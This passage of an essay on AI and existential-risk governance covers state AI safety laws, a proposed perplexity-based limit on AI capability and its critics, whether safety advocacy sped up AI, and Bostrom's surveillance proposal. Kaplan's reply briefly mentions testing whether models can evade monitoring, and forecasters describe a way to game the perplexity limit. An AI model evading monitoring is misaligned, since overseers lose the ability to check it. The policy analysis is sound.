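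States have begun to turn some of these promises into duties.

| Law | Starts | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

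The main duties in New York's law apply to companies with revenues above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is small for them. None of the three laws limits a model's capabilities.

Another gap in California's law is its definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which rests on the assumption that the most capable models need the most computing. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with less. Read literally, the definition would exclude those models.

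Federal rules are weaker. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The accord could matter a good deal if those auditors see material that METR's readers could not.

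### A proposed limit and a reply

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

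They did suggest a measure, which Pachocki had put forward the week before. Models first train by predicting the next piece of text, before any human feedback. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the piece that actually comes next, then over *N* pieces

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Lower is better, and better prediction usually means a more capable model.

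Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it does not reflect anything a model learns in later training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Such a limit would also encourage companies to rely more on later training, which may be less safe.

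Kaplan would add a measure of a model's ability after all training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) found another loophole. A model that never gives any probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. The forecasters also worried that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, so that AI could advance suddenly if the limit ended. They still thought the limit would be better than none, because companies could improve a shared rule once they had one. That seems right,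 provided the first version does not become an excuse for doing nothing else.

Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down slightly on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The 14-day wait leaves time to run some tests, but hardly enough to fix any problems they reveal.

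### Did the warnings speed up AI?

People in the field warned about losing control of AI when few computer scientists took the idea seriously, and they helped create surveys, tests and a research profession that governments now use.

But the same people also brought founders and money to the companies building the technology, and the record of this is unusually good:

- **DeepMind.** Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. Tallinn also invested. Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligence in his doctoral thesis.
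- **OpenAI.** Altman called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI, as Ough reports. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. They founded OpenAI that December with several others, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017.
- **Anthropic.** Former OpenAI employees worried about safety founded it in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round, of $124 million, and Bankman-Fried's companies put in about $500 million the next year.

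Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and credited him with helping DeepMind raise money and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reasons to tease a critic, but the investments are documented.

Some donors seem to have expected restraint in return. According to an online discussion, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, the impression that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made a firm public promise to that effect, and it has since released several of the most capable models in the world.

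It is much harder to say how different things would have been without the field. The technical advances behind modern AI came mostly from outside it. Hinton's group in Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and Google researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017 while working on translation. Google and Facebook were spending heavily on AI by 2013. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, someone would very probably have built similar systems, perhaps some years later and with fewer safety researchers on staff. Whether the delay would have done more good than the extra safety researchers depends on how much anyone would have used the time to prepare.

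Leike's work shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. Training on human feedback is a safety technique, but it also turned models that only continued text into assistants people would pay for.

The warning about mirror life led scientists to abandon their plans. Warnings about AI probably haven't had the same effect because the rewards are greater. Chemists can get most of the useful mirror molecules without making an organism, so they gave up little, but a warning that AI may become the most powerful technology ever made is also a reason to invest in it.

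### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics object that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, false information and lost jobs. A writer for Flux asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that discussing a hypothetical danger costs companies much less than dealing with an immediate one.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its present harms, and others about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants were more concerned about present harms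 than about catastrophe. According to the University of Zurich, the researchers concluded that discussing distant risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

This is good evidence of what the public thinks after reading a few headlines. The critics are at least as worried about politicians, donors and journalists, who have limited time and money, and an experiment with headlines cannot measure how they spend them. Researchers could compare how much legislative time and research funding went to the problem of discrimination by AI before and after the statement of May 2023, though the release of ChatGPT six months earlier would make the cause of any change hard to isolate.

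The suspicion about companies' motives is easier to check against their actions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, praised some of OpenAI's policy ideas in April. Calvin also pointed to Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly rules and whose largest donors include Brockman. Seven months later Brockman signed the call for limits on superintelligence. Both the donations and the signature may be sincere, since a person can want one strict international rule and few others. A company that wanted such limits could show it by supporting a law that enforced them.

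## Who may decide on humanity's behalf?

California can pass a law about AI companies, but the danger the law addresses threatens people everywhere, and nobody has the authority to make laws for all of them. Writers on existential risk often avoid this problem by treating humanity as a single agent. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength has outgrown its wisdom. Moynihan wants humanity to take responsibility for itself, and longtermists ask what it should do with its future.

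Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group may have no clear preference even if every member has one. Suppose three equally large blocs of countries must choose between banning a dangerous technology, licensing it and leaving it free. The first bloc prefers a ban, then licences, then freedom. The second prefers licences, then freedom, then a ban. The third prefers freedom, then a ban, then licences. Two blocs prefer a ban to licences, two prefer licences to freedom, and two prefer freedom to a ban. Whichever option wins, a majority would rather have had another. What "humanity" wants then depends on the voting procedure, so it matters who chooses the procedure.

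Referring to humanity as if it had a single will can be harmless shorthand. Governments did not need a theory of humanity's will to agree in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The shorthand causes trouble when a few people decide what humanity wants and everyone else has to live with the result.

### The "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp accuse existential risk research of doing this. When Cremer and Kemp published the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021, she worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and he at the Cambridge centre. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and divide it into three beliefs:

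1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, largely because posthuman lives would be better than ours.
2. Failing to realise that value, or losing the ability to, would be an existential catastrophe.
3. We have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a catastrophe, including by exceptional means.

Cremer and Kemp do not claim that every researcher holds all three beliefs. As evidence of the approach's influence, they counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk by May 2021, against 24 for the paper in which Liu and colleagues proposed looking at vulnerability and exposure. But one of Bostrom's papers came out sixteen years before Liu's, and people also cite papers they disagree with. The count shows that his work is well known, but not how many researchers share his beliefs.

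Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs affect even definitions that seem neutral. Ord does not specify what humanity's "potential" is. He wants people to make the world safe first and then take their time deciding what to do with it, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can protect humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, for example, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not. One reader of the paper answered that such a future is abhorrent because nearly half of all children would die. That is a good reason to agree with Ord about this case, but it is also a value judgement, so it supports Cremer and Kemp's claim that the definition is not neutral.

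Cremer and Kemp see the same influence on the field's priorities. Ord considers AI the greatest danger, yet the policies he recommends in *The Precipice* favour research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. They suspect that he and others assume technology cannot be stopped. Their counterexample is the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have ended most research on it. The comparison is not very close, since weather weapons were never expected to be as profitable as AI. The criticism also fits the field less well than it did in 2021, because some of the field's best-known members now want a worldwide halt to AI development.

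### The remedies and the replies

Cremer and Kemp want to separate four subjects that researchers usually study together: whether extinction would be bad, what kinds of society are worth having, how likely global catastrophes are, and how likely extinction is. Scientists could then estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp also want a wider range of people and methods in the field, and ordinary citizens to deliberate on and approve its policy recommendations.

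They argue for deliberation partly because diverse groups reason better, citing a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a more uniform group of individually better ones. In that model, however, everyone has the same goal and recognises a better answer when somebody finds it. This could describe engineers looking for a fault in a reactor, but not people who disagree about whether a posthuman future is worth any risk.

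The most detailed replies appeared online. One reader called the paper poorly argued and too broad, and complained that it ignored the case for "differential technological development", Bostrom's policy of delaying dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones. The policy rests on the idea that the order in which inventions arrive matters even if all of them arrive eventually. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had set out to identify unanswered questions, and that no other work in the field was expected to rebut every possible objection.

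The field's treatment of its critics was also disputed. Cremer and Kemp reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and said that senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication for fear of offending donors. They said they did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders publicly denied that it was, and MacAskill offered to help pay for critical research. It later emerged that Torres had worked with Kemp on an early draft, and some readers thought the paper should have disclosed this. Cremer replied that the people who opposed publication had not known of Torres's involvement, and that the paper had changed completely since that draft.

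The funders' assurances deserve some weight, but a critic can lose a grant without learning why. Comparing how critics and other researchers fared in later applications would be more informative. With so few large donors in the field, fear alone may discourage criticism, even of a donor who would not have minded it.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Cremer and Kemp take their main example of a dangerous proposal from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

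Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

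He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have reasons to use a hugely destructive technology | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
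| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours |
| 0 | A technology carries a danger that nobody has recognised | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

The case for surveillance comes mainly from Type 1. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would still succeed. If they stopped 99.99%, the expected number of successes would be 0.8, and the chance of at least one would be about 55%.

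Bostrom sees little hope in the alternatives. He supports avoiding particular dangerous lines of research, but thinks giving up technological development altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many it would take to cause a disaster.

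Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings and alerts officers, who can send the police or a drone. At his illustrative price of $140 a person, watching everybody would cost a little over a trillion dollars a year. Surveillance at home would not stop a state from striking first, which is the danger in Type 2a, so that case requires some authority over states. That authority might also have to impose surveillance on countries that refused it. Bostrom writes that if a single attack could kill billions, a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

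Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends any of this. His defenders point out that he discusses the dangers of such powers and offers no overall judgement. But he writes in his summary for policymakers that general protection against easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In a discussion of the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author argued that Bostrom does advocate such a system if black balls of this kind exist. That seems a fair reading. Bostrom recommends the system on that condition, but leaves open how likely the condition is to hold.

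### When the protection is the danger

Governments often keep powers they acquire in a crisis. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and which broadly underpinned a vast surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disasters' severity. The link may not be causal, since badly governed countries may have both more emergency powers and weaker buildings. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) reports that many scholars have similar worries about treating climate change as a security matter, because this often goes with secrecy and suspended rights.

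Bostrom's definitions give a further reason for caution. They count a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe, but they count a disaster that kills 15% of humanity as one only if people never recover. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of such a disaster from 10% to 1% but added a 2% chance of permanent tyranny. Under his maxipok rule, the surveillance would be worth having only if more than two in nine of the disasters it prevented would have become existential catastrophes.

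Bostrom acknowledges the danger of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests that governments could build the surveillance system in advance but hardly use it, and that several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could see a recording. This safeguard works only while the bodies stay independent, and a would-be dictator would try to end that independence. His smaller proposals carry much less risk. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous microbes. These measures would not protect against every black ball, but they address a known danger without filming the whole population.

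### Whose security?

Sears (2020) argued in *Existential Security* that security policy should put the survival of humankind first. Governments usually try to protect their own state, which he thought could make threats to humanity worse. In an arms race, for example, each side may feel safer with more weapons while the world becomes more dangerous.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcomed the attempt to think the idea through, but doubted that security could shift so easily from protecting states to protecting humanity. Governments developed national security practices, including secrecy and emergency measures, to protect states. If governments apply them to the whole planet, somebody has to decide what humanity needs and which emergency measures are justified. The most powerful states are best placed to do so, and they might then pursue their own interests in humanity's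 name. Hobson and Corry add that risks are vaguer and more distant than threats, so a policy of securing people against every risk has no natural limit.

Bostrom's paper gives Hobson and Corry some support. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be sufficient. But an unequal arrangement may be better than none. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons recognised five countries as nuclear powers and barred its other members from having the weapons. It gave the five a lasting privilege and probably made nuclear war less likely. Hobson and Corry's objection is a good reason to ask who gains from a policy, but not a sufficient reason to reject the policy.

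In *Calamity Theory*, Woods and Schuster worry that the word "humanity" obscures some people. In the chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they argue that societies expose some people to much more danger than others, for instance through racism or poverty, and that reducing existential risk makes sense only when it addresses such concrete suffering. "Only" is too strong, because an astronomer who finds a dangerous asteroid helps everyone without studying poverty. But most global catastrophes would leave survivors, and a single risk estimate does not show who they would be. Solar geoengineering, for example, might lower the average temperature while reducing rainfall in some regions, and the people there could reasonably ask who had agreed to it.

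Woods and Schuster also doubt that any combination of surveillance and benevolent dictatorship could stop every attacker. They want new forms of democracy instead, possibly including some kind of planetary government, though they admit that people would still have to invent it.

### People who have no vote

Democracy also excludes people, because those not yet born cannot vote. Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives implies more than a million future people for every person now alive, so even a unanimous vote today would leave out nearly everyone with an interest in whether humanity survives. The reader who called *Democratising Risk* poorly argued also complained that it did not mention this problem.

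Future people cannot vote today, which weakens the case for leaving everything to present majorities but does not give experts the right to decide instead. Nobody can ask future people what risks they would accept, so whoever speaks for them has to guess, and may attribute their own values to them. A government can appoint an official to defend later generations, as the Welsh government has done, and can dismiss one who proves unfit, but self-appointed guardians are accountable to no one.

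Bostrom's argument that states may act too slowly is harder to answer. They have failed for decades to remove the danger of nuclear war, though everyone knows about it, and a new way to cause mass destruction might leave them only days to respond. Debate can also spread dangerous knowledge. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb. To persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret.

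But a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, as Bostrom himself says, so there would be time to ask people whether they wanted it. Parliaments can also decide in calm times what officials may do in an emergency and when those powers expire. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, but less often than it may seem. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published their reasoning while nobody could yet make them.

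### What people say when asked

Cremer and Kemp say that the techno-utopian approach is probably rare among the world's population, but they have little direct evidence. They cite a survey of philosophers, who are not representative of humanity, in which 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

The British and American surveys by Schubert, Coleman and their colleagues support neither side fully, because people's answers about extinction depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Britain and the United States also have only about 5% of the world's people, so these results cannot show what humanity thinks.

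Whether most people oppose using nuclear weapons depends on the question they are asked. Cremer and Kemp argue that voters would restrain reckless governments because most people oppose using these weapons. But in a 2017 study by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

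Citizens' assemblies are held because people may judge differently after they have had time to learn and discuss. Cremer and Kemp mention that climate assemblies have recommended far-reaching policies, including laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. In France, the organisers of one of the best-known assemblies drew 150 people by lot in 2019 and asked them how to cut the country's emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, in a socially fair way. The members heard from experts over several months and made 149 proposals. President Macron rejected three at once, and the law that parliament passed in 2021 weakened or left out many others.

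The French assembly showed that ordinary people can produce detailed policy on a complicated danger, but not how much danger they would accept, because the government had already set the target. The Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world deliberated online about the climate, came closer to representing humanity. However, each member stood for nearly 80 million people, and governments were free to ignore the assembly's declaration. A useful next step would be to ask similar groups in several countries whether they would accept the surveillance Bostrom described to avoid a given chance of disaster, varying that chance between groups.

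### Questions of fact and questions of authority

Evidence could settle some of these disputes, such as whether mass surveillance stops attacks and whether citizens who have deliberated judge risks better than experts do. But no experiment can show whether people alive today may gamble with the existence of later generations, or whether one country may force another to give up its privacy laws.

Many decisions involve both questions of fact and value judgements. Immunologists can investigate whether the body would fight off mirror bacteria. If they put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, somebody would still have to decide whether that was too high, and whether other countries could compel a government that disagreed. Experts can make such judgements without noticing. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's people reflects his view of how bad a disaster must be to justify drastic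 measures, and his expertise gives him no more authority on that question than anyone else has.
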